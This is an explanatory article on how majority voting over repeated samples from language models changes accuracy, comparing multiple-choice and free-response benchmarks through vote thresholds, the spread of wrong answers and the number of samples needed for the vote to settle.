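# Predicting the gains from sampling more answers: multiple-choice and free-response benchmarks

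## Sampling many answers and choosing one

Repeated sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program asks the model the same question many times and reduces the answers to one, usually by a vote in which the most frequent answer wins. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of answers, but the benefit varies widely between benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure models. The same model may gain fifteen percentage points in accuracy from voting on one benchmark and three on another.

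### Why the answers vary

A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same question yields nearly the same response every time. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the probabilities according to a setting called the temperature, then draws a token at random from the result. At any temperature above zero, two runs can pick different tokens early on and then reason differently, so that one sets up an equation correctly while the other drops a minus sign.

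*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which uses a parser to extract the final answer from each sampled response and then selects the most frequent one. Many differently worded responses can end in the same number, so the probability that a model answers "36" is the total probability of all the responses that end in 36. The model's answer distribution for a question is the list of these probabilities, one for each possible final answer. The success probability is the probability of the correct answer, and the modal answer is the most probable answer, whether right or wrong. Single-sample accuracy, the baseline for any gain, is the average success probability over all the questions in a benchmark.

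### Three readings of the same ten answers

In an invented example, the correct answer to a question is 36. A model answers 48 with probability 45%, 36 with probability 30%, 24 with probability 15% and 18 with probability 10%. Ten samples from the model include 48 five times, 36 three times, and 24 and 18 once each.

Coverage, also written pass@n, measures whether at least one of the n samples is correct, and here at least one is. The chance of that on this question is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% for one sample, 83% for five and 97% for ten.

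The plurality vote returns 48, which is wrong. Researchers also call this rule self-consistency or majority voting. The second name is imprecise, because a strict majority needs more than half the votes and 48 has only half. Plurality and strict majority are equivalent when there are only two possible answers.

Best-of-n uses a scoring model to rate the ten responses and returns the one with the highest rating. If that response ended in 24, best-of-n returns 24. A better scorer would have given the highest rating to one of the three responses that ended in 36.

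So the same ten samples count as a success for coverage but produce two different wrong answers under the other two rules. Coverage does not choose an answer, so somebody still has to recognise the correct one among the samples. A test suite can do that for code and a proof checker for formal proofs, but most questions have no such check. Best-of-n uses a scorer to choose instead, and with a perfect scorer it would match coverage.

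Actual scorers fall well short of a perfect scorer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, drew five answers per question from the open model GPT-OSS-20B on a mathematics contest. Picking one of the five at random gave 76.3% accuracy, using the best of three reward models (scorers trained to rate responses) gave 80.0%, and taking a plain vote gave 85.4%. At least one of the five was correct 91.0% of the time, which is the accuracy a perfect scorer would reach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, also found that voting beat nearly all the more elaborate schemes they tried on two models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Voting is therefore the natural default when no checker exists, and its gain is the one worth predicting.

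### Where the vote settles

Coverage never falls as the sample count grows, because another sample can add a correct answer to the pool but cannot remove one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that coverage converges to the share of questions the model has any chance of answering correctly, though convergence can be slow and often follows a power law.

The vote behaves differently. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give each answer approaches that answer's probability as samples accumulate. In the invented question, the share of 48s approaches 45% and the share of 36s, the correct answer, approaches 30%. With one sample, the model is right 30% of the time. With a hundred, 36 wins the vote only about 4% of the time, and that chance approaches zero as more samples are drawn. If 36 had been the most probable answer, the chance would have approached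 one. Vote accuracy on a single question therefore approaches either zero or one, unless answers tie exactly for most probable.

The number of samples that majority voting needs to reliably pick the modal answer grows roughly with the inverse square of that answer's lead over the runner-up. A lead of one percentage point therefore requires about 225 times as many samples as a lead of fifteen points.

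Averaging the ones and zeros over a benchmark gives the modal-hit rate, the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Vote accuracy tends to this rate as the number of samples grows, so the eventual gain from voting is the modal-hit rate minus single-sample accuracy. Bay and Yearick call the modal-hit rate a ceiling, which is slightly misleading because vote accuracy can rise above it before falling back toward it.

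Komiyama and colleagues published per-question tables for 85 answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each of the 30 questions of the 2025 contest. Single-sample accuracy was 74.4%. The most frequent answer was correct on 27 questions, a modal-hit rate of 90.0%, and at least one of the 85 answers was correct on 29. On question 13, only 17 of the 85 answers (20%) were correct, but no wrong answer was as common, so voting gets the question right. Voting gets question 30 wrong because the incorrect answer 188 came up more often than the correct one, which the model gave 14 times (16%). Compared with taking a single answer, voting gains the equivalent of 4.9 correct answers on the 27 questions and loses 0.2 on the other three. A rule that required a strict majority would have got 25 questions right.

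The gap between coverage and the vote can be much larger than that. Bay and Yearick computed both from 256 stored answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Coverage reached 88%, while the vote levelled off at 45%, after making most of its gain by 64 samples. The gap is smaller for newer models. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 contest questions from 2025 and 2026. The vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was correct in 87.7%.

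### Four options or a thousand integers

Benchmarks differ in what they accept as an answer. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by doctoral-level experts. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, called distractors. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the contest in the example above, is a free-response test. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the model must produce it without options to choose from.

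A wrong answer on GPQA Diamond must be one of three letters, while AIME allows hundreds of different wrong answers, and models give many of them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 eight times on each of 90 AIME problems, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Across all the problems and samples, each combination of model size and reasoning mode produced between 143 and 324 distinct answers, compared with four on GPQA Diamond, where only four are possible.

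The answer format also affects how much coverage shows about a model's ability. Sixteen random guesses include the correct answer 99% of the time on a four-option question, but less than 2% of the time on an AIME problem. High coverage on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the questions.

### Drawing the curve from stored answers

A vote-accuracy curve plots accuracy under voting against the number of samples, n. Researchers estimate every point on the curve from one stored pool of answers to each question. They draw random subsets of size n from the pool, take the vote in each subset, and average the results over subsets and questions. Coverage can be calculated without drawing subsets. If c of the N stored answers to a question are correct, the chance that n answers drawn from the pool without replacement include a correct one is 1 − C(N − c,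 n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives both procedures and breaks ties at random. Two samples are therefore no better than one on average, because the two answers either agree or one of them is picked at random. Accuracy can only start to change at the third sample.

Komiyama and colleagues kept a pool of at least 80 answers per question, while Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, kept 1,024 and replayed them in 128 random orders of 256. Pool size matters most at the right-hand end of the curve. As n approaches N, the subsets become nearly identical, and at n = N only one is left, so a smooth line there does not show that the estimate is precise. The most frequent answer in the pool is also used as an estimate of the true modal answer, and may differ from it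 when two answers are almost equally common.

Responses without a readable answer can also distort the measured gain. If they count as errors at n = 1 but are left out of larger votes, part of the gain comes only from other samples supplying a readable answer.

### How much the vote adds

The method dates from 2022, when Wang, Wei and colleagues tested it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They used PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. The lower figure comes from greedy decoding rather than a single random sample, so the difference is not exactly the gain from going from one sample to 40. For the same model, the gain ranged from 17.9 points on GSM8K down to 1.1 on an easy set of school science questions.

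The models of 2025 and 2026 start from a much higher baseline. The table gives single-sample accuracy and the estimated limit of the vote, both in per cent, for the six open models that Komiyama and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 → 80.0 | 67.0 → 70.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
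| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 69.2 | 94.5 → 96.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 60.0 → 73.3 | 58.4 → 62.6 | 93.8 → 95.6 |

Most of this gain comes from the early samples. Zhou and colleagues found that the average score of five models on AIME and GPQA Diamond rose only from 78.27% with 32 samples to 78.71% with 256, which took eight times the computation.

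The gains on MATH-500 are small because there is little room for improvement. Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, in each case a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on the same benchmark with 15 samples, although a second model picked the most consistent answer instead of the answers being counted.

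Larger changes in accuracy on easy questions deserve some suspicion. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) took five samples on each of 100 GSM8K questions. With voting, GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. Those baselines are barely above what PaLM reached with voting in 2022. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, which may well have cut some answers short, in which case the results are weak evidence about the effect of voting.

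However, room for improvement does not explain the rest of the table. EXAONE-Deep starts at similar scores on AIME (62.7%) and GPQA Diamond (66.1%), but gains 14.0 points on AIME and only 3.1 on GPQA Diamond. Phi-4-reasoning and Nemotron-Nano show the same pattern. AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so the exact sizes of the gains are rough. But rounding is unlikely to explain why all three models gain at least nine points more on AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

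There are four views on how to predict the gain on a benchmark that nobody has yet sampled heavily. The first is that free-response questions gain more than multiple-choice ones, because errors can scatter over many values instead of three distractors. The second is that format matters only as a proxy for how widely the wrong answers are spread, and that voting works less well when errors concentrate on one wrong answer. The third is that the gain depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, because voting raises accuracy on some and lowers it on others, and the balance determines the shape of the curve. The fourth is to set causes aside, fit a curve to accuracy at a few small sample counts, and extend it.

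## The case for predicting the gain from answer format

Answer format is the easiest of the four predictors to use, because anyone can count the answers a question allows before sampling from a model. The argument for it starts from the plurality rule, under which the correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. When the errors are spread over many possible wrong answers, each wrong answer gets fewer votes.

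### How large a share the correct answer needs

Suppose a question has K options and a model picks the correct one with probability q. Suppose also that its errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 options, so that each has probability (1 − q)/(K − 1). With enough samples the most probable answer wins, so the vote ends up correct when

q > (1 − q)/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 gives Kq − q > 1 − q, which simplifies to q > 1/K. The threshold is 1/2 for two options, 1/4 for four, 1/10 for ten and 1/1000 for AIME's thousand possible answers. It approaches zero for a free-response question with no limit on the possible answers. If errors almost never coincide, a correct answer that appears in 2% of samples will win the vote once enough samples are drawn.

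Liu (2026) proves this threshold in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* and adds that vote accuracy tends to 1/K exactly at the threshold, because all the options tie.

The idea goes back to Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions. If each voter is independently right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options, K, and noted that a better than 1/K chance of being right is enough when errors are spread equally over the wrong options. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) finds the same threshold for workers who label data. As workers are added, the share of wrongly labelled items tends to zero if their average accuracy is above 1/K and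 to one if it is below. Human voters influence one another, whereas repeated samples from a model are independent draws, so the theorem arguably fits models better than electorates.

The threshold applies to each question separately, so its effect on a whole benchmark depends on how success probabilities are distributed across the questions. If they are spread uniformly between zero and one, single-sample accuracy is 50% in any format. The share of questions above the threshold is 1 − 1/K, so as more answers are sampled, the vote's accuracy approaches 50% with two options, 75% with four, 90% with ten and 99.9% with a thousand. In this artificial case, changing only the format raises the eventual gain from zero to almost 50 percentage points.

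Format should also affect how many samples it takes to get the gain. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, the correct answer leads each of them by (Kq − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of options and q is the success probability. At a success probability of 30%, the lead is 7 percentage points with four options, 22 with ten and 30 with a thousand. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, gives a rule of thumb that a vote has settled once the likely ranges of the top two answers' vote shares, two standard deviations either way, no longer overlap. By that rule, settling the vote takes roughly 700 samples with four options, about 40 with ten and fewer than 20 with a thousand.

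However, a success probability barely above the threshold is of little practical use. List and Goodin considered a case with four options, where each voter has a 26% chance of choosing the correct one and chances of 25%, 25% and 24% of choosing the others. Even with 1,001 voters, the correct option wins outright only 47.6% of the time.

### Why errors collide when there are few options

Three samples are enough to show the mechanism. The vote overrules the first sample only if the second and third agree with each other and disagree with the first. (If all three differ, a random tie-break does no better or worse on average than keeping the first.) The second and third samples correct a wrong first answer with probability q²(1 − q). They overturn a correct first answer only if both are wrong in the same way, which has probability q(1 − q)²/(K − 1) when errors are even. Subtracting one from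 the other gives the change in accuracy:

q(1 − q) × (Kq − 1)/(K − 1).

The number of options affects only how often two errors match and outvote a correct answer, not how often the vote corrects an error. With two options, any two errors match. If errors are spread evenly, two of them match a third of the time with four options and about one time in a thousand on AIME. Any four wrong answers to a four-option question must include a matching pair.

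| Options | Threshold | Chance that two errors match | Change from three votes at q = 30% | Change from three votes at q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −8.4 points | +4.8 points |
| 4 | 25% | 33% | +1.4 points | +11.2 points |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | +4.7 points | +13.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | +6.3 points | +14.4 points |

Most of the difference arises between two and ten options. If answer format predicts the gain, a ten-option benchmark should have a gain closer to AIME's than to GPQA Diamond's.

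Real multiple-choice questions are probably worse for voting than the table suggests, because test writers do not pick wrong options at random. A good distractor is the answer produced by a particular mistake, such as forgetting to halve a product. Models that make different mistakes on a free-response question end with different numbers, but on a multiple-choice question, a model whose number is not listed must choose an option that is. The most plausible distractor can then collect errors that would otherwise have been spread across different answers.

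Some evidence suggests that distractors that mislead students also tend to mislead models. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested ten open models on 3,202 four-option questions, each of which at least 50 students had answered. When the models chose among lettered options, between 49% and 59% of their errors fell on the students' most common wrong answer, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly. The share fell to between 39% and 44% when the researchers scored the text of each option separately, without presenting the options together. Each model gave only one answer per question, so these figures don't measure how often repeated samples give the same wrong answer, but they suggest that presenting a list of well-written options concentrates errors on particular wrong answers.

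Different models also tend to choose the same distractor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test of 15 models, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote across all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best of 15 models is a harder baseline than the average one, and voting across models differs from voting across samples from one model. Still, samples from a single model seem unlikely to reflect more varied misconceptions than answers from 15 separate models.

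The results in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) support the basic prediction that free-response questions gain more. Oh and Lee voted over ten samples on three free-response benchmarks (two of mathematics and one of trivia) and three multiple-choice ones (academic knowledge, common sense and popular misconceptions). For every model, the average gain over a single response was at least twice as large on the free-response benchmarks: 10.8 points against 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.8 against 1.4 for Qwen3-8B, and 1.9 against 0.6 for Llama-3.3-70B. But the six benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so these results don't establish that format caused the difference.

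### Why coverage moves the other way

When questions have few answer options, voting is less useful but coverage looks better. A random guess among K options is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, so n random guesses cover 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ of the questions on average. Sixteen guesses cover 99% of questions with four options, 81% with ten options, and 1.6% on AIME. A wide gap between coverage and voting accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark may therefore reflect guessing rather than correct solutions that the vote failed to select.

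Guessing raises single-sample accuracy too. Suppose a model knows the answer with probability s and otherwise guesses evenly among four options. A score of 66% then corresponds to an s of only 55%. The vote depends on the correct answer's lead over each wrong option, which equals s, so two benchmarks with the same single-sample score can gain quite different amounts from voting.

One way to remove this advantage is to add options without writing new ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions and asks the model to match each question to its answer. Pooling five four-option questions gives 20 options and lowers the chance of guessing any one answer correctly from 25% to 5%. This should not hurt a model that recognises the right answer, but a model that had only eliminated three bad options may now choose an answer from another question. If errors spread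 evenly over the pool, the voting threshold would also fall to 5%. An even spread seems unlikely, since an option written for a question about enzymes is rarely tempting in one about planetary orbits, so the number of plausible options probably grows much less than the total.

Free-response answers can be guessable too. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) suspected that luck explained much of an earlier result that had looked like hidden ability in very small models. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, had solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH competition dataset in one attempt, but 57% within 10,000 attempts. They suspected luck because a few answers recur so often. In MATH's training set, the most common answers are 2, 1, 3 and 6, and 85 of the 100 most frequent are integers.

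They compared three ways of producing k candidate answers:

- Sampling k answers from the model.
- Listing the k most frequent answers in the training set, without reading the question.
- Taking a few samples from the model, at most ten, and filling the remaining places from the list.

The tests used 128 MATH problems and 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works, with k up to 1,000. On MATH, a thousand samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct covered 97% of the problems, while a list of the thousand most frequent training answers covered 73%. Ten samples followed by 990 answers from that list covered 91%, so the first ten samples provided most of the model's gain over blind guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the mixture and full sampling each covered 83% at k = 100, but at k = 1,000 the mixture covered 87% and full sampling covered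 94%.

Yona and colleagues also rescaled each model's coverage so that a model scores zero if it matches the list and one if it solves every problem. On that scale, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reaches about 0.89 at a thousand samples. All eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, fall below zero, even though their ordinary coverage curves rise steadily. The researchers read ten responses in which the largest Pythia model had reached a correct answer and found faulty reasoning in nine.

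On EntityQuestions, the list overtook all four models tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, once k was large enough. The result varied with the kind of question. Listing answers beat sampling from the model on questions about the position an athlete plays, which have only 52 distinct answers in the training data, but sampling did better on questions about the names of people's children, which have 9,608. Both kinds of question are free-response, but the ones about athletes' positions behave much more like multiple-choice questions.

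The comparison somewhat favors the list, because its thousand answers are all different, while a thousand samples from a model contain many repeats. The models are also old, and current ones solve most MATH problems on the first attempt. Neither point changes the conclusion that a rise in coverage at large sample counts is evidence of ability only to the extent that it exceeds what guessing would achieve. The guessing curve differs from one benchmark to another. Problems first solved at large sample counts also add almost nothing to the accuracy of voting, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples is almost never the most frequent.

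### Grouping answers that mean the same thing

The low threshold for free-response questions depends on counting correct answers as votes for the same answer. This is automatic with lettered options, but with free responses a program has to determine whether two answers are equivalent, and its mistakes can cancel the advantage of having many possible answers.

A standard example is 1/√3 and √3/3, which are the same number. Suppose that number is the correct answer, and a model gives each form 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The wrong answer wins if votes are counted by matching text, but the correct answer wins by 40% to 30% if the two forms are counted as the same number.

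Hugging Face's 2024 guide, *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, describes the usual check for whether two answers are equivalent. An algebra program subtracts one from the other and tests whether the result simplifies to zero. This works for a few answers, but 256 samples make 32,640 pairs, and the team found that comparing them could take longer than generating the responses. They instead rewrote each answer in a standard form and counted identical forms. AIME avoids most of this difficulty because every answer is a whole number.

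We can't use algebra to match equivalent computer programs or summaries. When the possible answers are unlimited, both correct responses and errors vary widely. Two correct programs rarely match character for character, so under exact matching nearly every sample gets only one vote, and the plurality vote becomes a random pick with no gain.

Several methods replace exact matching with similarity. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method starts with each response in its own group, repeatedly merges the nearest groups, and then keeps the division that separates the groups most cleanly. It treats the largest group as the winning answer and returns the response closest to that group's centre.

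On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, going from one sample to 256 raised accuracy from 66.0% to 70.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.5% to 88.1% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1% at 64 samples, then fell to 80.6% at 256. On news summaries, the average score for word overlap with a reference summary rose by less than one point out of 100 for both smaller models.

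Grouping answers by similarity gains less than counting them exactly on MATH-500, where both are possible. Llama-3.1-8B started at 52.8%. With 256 samples, grouping the full responses raised this to 63.9%, grouping only the final answers raised it to 69.2%, and an ordinary vote raised it to 71.9%. Grouping by full text therefore gained 11 points, compared with 19 from voting. Two solutions can reach the same answer by different routes, and their embeddings reflect the route as well as the answer.

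It is also unclear how much of that gain comes from agreement in the voting sense. Ontalvilla and colleagues tried returning the response nearest the centre of all the samples, without grouping them first. For Llama this scored 63.9%, the same as with groups, so avoiding unusual responses was enough. For Qwen it scored 85.3%, against 89.9% with groups, which suggests that the groups mattered for that model.

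"Free response" is too broad a category for predicting the gain. Matching AIME answers can be counted directly, and matching algebraic expressions can be counted after some work, but agreement among programs or summaries can only be estimated. The number of possible answers grows from AIME to programs and summaries, but the gain that voting can achieve may shrink.

### The assumption behind the threshold

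The 1/K threshold holds only if errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Without that assumption, a correct answer with a probability above 1/2 always wins in the limit of many samples, and one with a probability below 1/K always loses, because at least one wrong answer must be more probable. Between those values, the result depends on how the errors are divided among the wrong answers, which the format doesn't determine.

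That undecided range runs from 25% to 50% on a four-option question and from 0.1% to 50% on AIME, so the format with the lowest threshold also relies most on the assumption. For example, GPT-OSS-20B failed question 30 of the 2025 contest even though the correct answer's share was about 160 times the threshold, because too many of its wrong answers were the same number.

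## The case for predicting the gain from the spread of wrong answers

GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer about equally often on questions 13 and 30 of the 2025 AIME, but the correct answer won the vote only on question 13. On question 30, the model gave its most common wrong answer more often.

Cases like these suggest that the result of a plurality vote depends on whether the correct answer gets more votes than the most common wrong answer. Other answers matter only through the votes they take from those two. If so, the number of options is only a rough guide to how common the top wrong answer will be, and a better predictor would measure how often that answer occurs.

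### The same success probability with opposite results

Liu isolates the effect with a three-option question that a model answers correctly with probability q. The errors either all fall on one wrong option (the concentrated case) or split evenly between the two wrong options (the scattered case).

With three votes, the correct answer wins outright if it appears at least twice. Whether the errors are scattered or concentrated, the probability of that is q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 35.2% when q is 40%. With scattered errors, the three samples can also all differ, which happens with probability 6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 21.6%. A random tie-break then picks the correct answer a third of the time, adding 7.2 percentage points for a total of 42.4%. Concentrated errors can't produce a three-way tie, so the total stays at 35.2%.

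Three votes therefore lower accuracy by 4.8 points when errors are concentrated and raise it by 2.4 points when they are scattered. More votes widen this difference, because the correct answer is less common than its rival in the concentrated case (40% against 60%) but more common than either rival in the scattered case (40% against 30% each).

| Votes | All errors on one option | Errors split evenly |
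|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 42.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| 25 | 15% | about 60% |
| 100 | 2% | about 82% |
| No limit | 0% | 100% |

Liu proves that such a pair exists for every success probability strictly between zero and one and for every number of options from three up. Therefore, no formula that uses only success probabilities can predict vote accuracy on questions with more than two possible answers.

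A small extension of the example gives a general rule. Let c be the share of a model's errors that fall on the most common wrong answer. That answer then has probability c(1 − q), and with enough samples the correct answer wins if

q > c(1 − q), which is the same as q > c/(1 + c).

If every error is the same, c is 1 and the correct answer needs more than half the votes. If errors spread evenly over K − 1 wrong options, c is 1/(K − 1) and the threshold is 1/K, as in the argument about format. The number of options only limits how small c can get. If half the errors on a free-response question are the same wrong answer, the threshold is 33%, higher than the 25% for a four-option question with evenly spread errors.

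The start of the curve depends on a slightly different quantity. Three votes change accuracy on a question by

q × [q(1 − q) − M],

where M is the chance that two samples give the same wrong answer. In Liu's example q(1 − q) is 0.24, while M is 0.36 for concentrated errors and 0.18 for scattered ones, so the first steps go in opposite directions.

M counts matches on every wrong answer, but only the most common wrong answer affects accuracy in the long run, so M and the long-run result can disagree. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 31% of the time, and that its other answers never repeat. Three votes raise accuracy from 30% to about 33%, and a hundred raise it to about 45%. But the wrong answer leads by one percentage point, and by 10,000 votes accuracy has fallen to about 10%. Accuracy on a single question can therefore rise and then fall when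 most errors scatter and one wrong answer is slightly more common than the correct one. With only two possible answers, accuracy on each question moves in one direction or stays flat.

### Putting a number on the spread

Bay and Yearick summarise an answer distribution by its effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. Σp² is the chance that two samples agree, so its reciprocal is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same chance of agreement. Liu's concentrated case has 1.9 effective answers and the scattered case 2.9. A question with four options can have at most four, while an AIME problem could in principle have a thousand.

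The measure treats right and wrong answers alike. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake also has 1.9 effective answers, and voting works very well on that question. So the effective number can predict the gain only if it is combined with the success probability or computed over the wrong answers alone.

Researchers who study school tests have faced a similar choice of measure. When a class does badly on a question, the spread of wrong answers helps the teacher tell whether the students share a misconception or are guessing. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, measure this spread with Shannon entropy, −Σp log₂ p, rather than an older measure that adds up squared shares, as the effective number does. The sum of squares responds most to the largest cluster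 of wrong answers, while entropy responds more to how many different wrong answers there are. Diener and colleagues prefer entropy because they want to know how many kinds of mistake a class is making.

For voting, the largest cluster of wrong answers matters more, and even the sum of squares can rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose half the errors on one question are identical and the other half are divided equally among fifty answers. On a second question, three wrong answers each take 30% of the errors and a fourth takes 10%. The first question's errors have a higher effective number (3.9 against 3.6) and about twice the entropy. But its top wrong answer is a stronger rival, so the correct answer needs 33% of the samples to win, compared with 23% on the second question. The top wrong answer's share of the errors, c, is therefore the best single figure for how wrong answers affect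 the vote.

### How many samples a close contest needs

The gap between the two most probable answers, p₁ − p₂, largely determines how long the vote takes to settle. Written out, the number of samples required by the rule of thumb from the discussion of format is

n = 4(√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For probabilities of 40% and 30%, this comes to about 360 samples. The rule is fairly strict, because in Liu's scattered case a vote over that many samples is right about 98% of the time.

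The gap does not fully determine the number of samples needed. Probabilities of 12% and 2% also differ by ten points, but the rule then gives only about 86 samples, because the counts of rarer answers fluctuate less. Scattered errors can therefore reduce the number of samples needed as well as lower the threshold.

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, give a formula that captures both effects. They prove that the chance of a vote over x samples missing the modal answer is at most about

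exp(−x(√p₁ − √p₂)²),

apart from a correction to the exponent that shrinks as x grows.

The square roots come from following the leader's margin over one rival. Each new sample raises the margin by one vote with probability p₁, lowers it by one with probability p₂, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The Chernoff bound shows that the chance of the margin being zero or negative after x samples is at most (1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁/t + p₂t)ˣ for any t above 1. This bound is smallest at t = √(p₁/p₂), where it equals (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ˣ, which is no larger than the exponential. Most questions have more than one rival, and a free-response question may have hundreds, so the proof pools the rarest answers into one to keep a long list of them from weakening the result.

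The bound halves about every 97 samples for probabilities of 40% and 30%, and about every 16 for 12% and 2%. An earlier bound used only the gap between the probabilities, which is 10 percentage points in both cases, so it required about 600 samples in each to reduce the chance of missing the modal answer to 5%. Without the correction term, the newer bound requires about 420 and 70 samples, respectively.

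Feng and colleagues compared the formula with simulated votes. They drew 100 answers to each question from three open models on MATH, GPQA Diamond and MMLU (a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge), and measured how fast the vote's errors disappeared. In the four combinations of model and benchmark that they plot, the correlation between the predicted and measured rates was between 0.86 and 1.00. The measured rate was typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the predicted one, as expected, because the formula gives an upper bound on the error. But the simulated votes came from the same stored answers that supplied p₁ and p₂, so the test supports the formula but doesn't show that its inputs can be estimated from a few samples.

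The number of samples a vote needs to settle depends mostly on how far apart the two leading answers are. Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide, that the vote settles after a number of samples on the order of the effective number of answers, which measures how many answers are in serious contention. This guide is unreliable when the contest is close. Liu's scattered case has 2.9 effective answers, yet a vote over three samples is right only 42% of the time, and a vote over a hundred is still wrong nearly one time in five.

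All of these formulas concern the modal answer, so on a question where the most common wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one, a wide gap between the two makes the vote fail with fewer samples.

### How much of the gain comes from scattered errors

Bay and Yearick's measurements of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500 show how much the spread of wrong answers can affect the gain from voting. The model was right in about 27% of its samples, and only 20% of the problems had a success probability above one half. If all the wrong answers to each problem had been the same, a vote over many samples would have got only those problems right, lowering accuracy from 27% to 20%. Instead, voting raised accuracy to 45%.

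So the vote was right on about 225 of the 500 problems. On about 125 of those, most of the model's answers were wrong, but the wrong answers varied so much that the correct one was still the most common. Without that variation, voting would have lost seven points instead of gaining 18.

The median problem had about 13 effective answers. Bay and Yearick call the distribution sharply concentrated, because the 256 samples for each problem could have produced far more. For predicting the vote, it is more useful to compare 13 with the maximum of four on a four-option question. The square of the largest probability can't exceed Σp², so on a problem with 13 or more effective answers, no answer has a probability above 28%. This means that on about half the problems no answer came close to a majority, and the correct one could lead with a modest share.

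Coverage was still 43 points above the vote's accuracy. When wrong answers are scattered, a correct answer needs a smaller share of the samples to win the vote, but one that appears only a few times still loses to a wrong answer that keeps recurring.

Errors mattered less on GSM8K. Bay and Yearick used stored logs of 10,000 answers per problem from two older models. Voting raised accuracy from 77% with one sample to 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 93% to 97% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Coverage reached 100% for both. So on 13% of the problems, the smaller model produced the correct answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, but a wrong answer won the vote.

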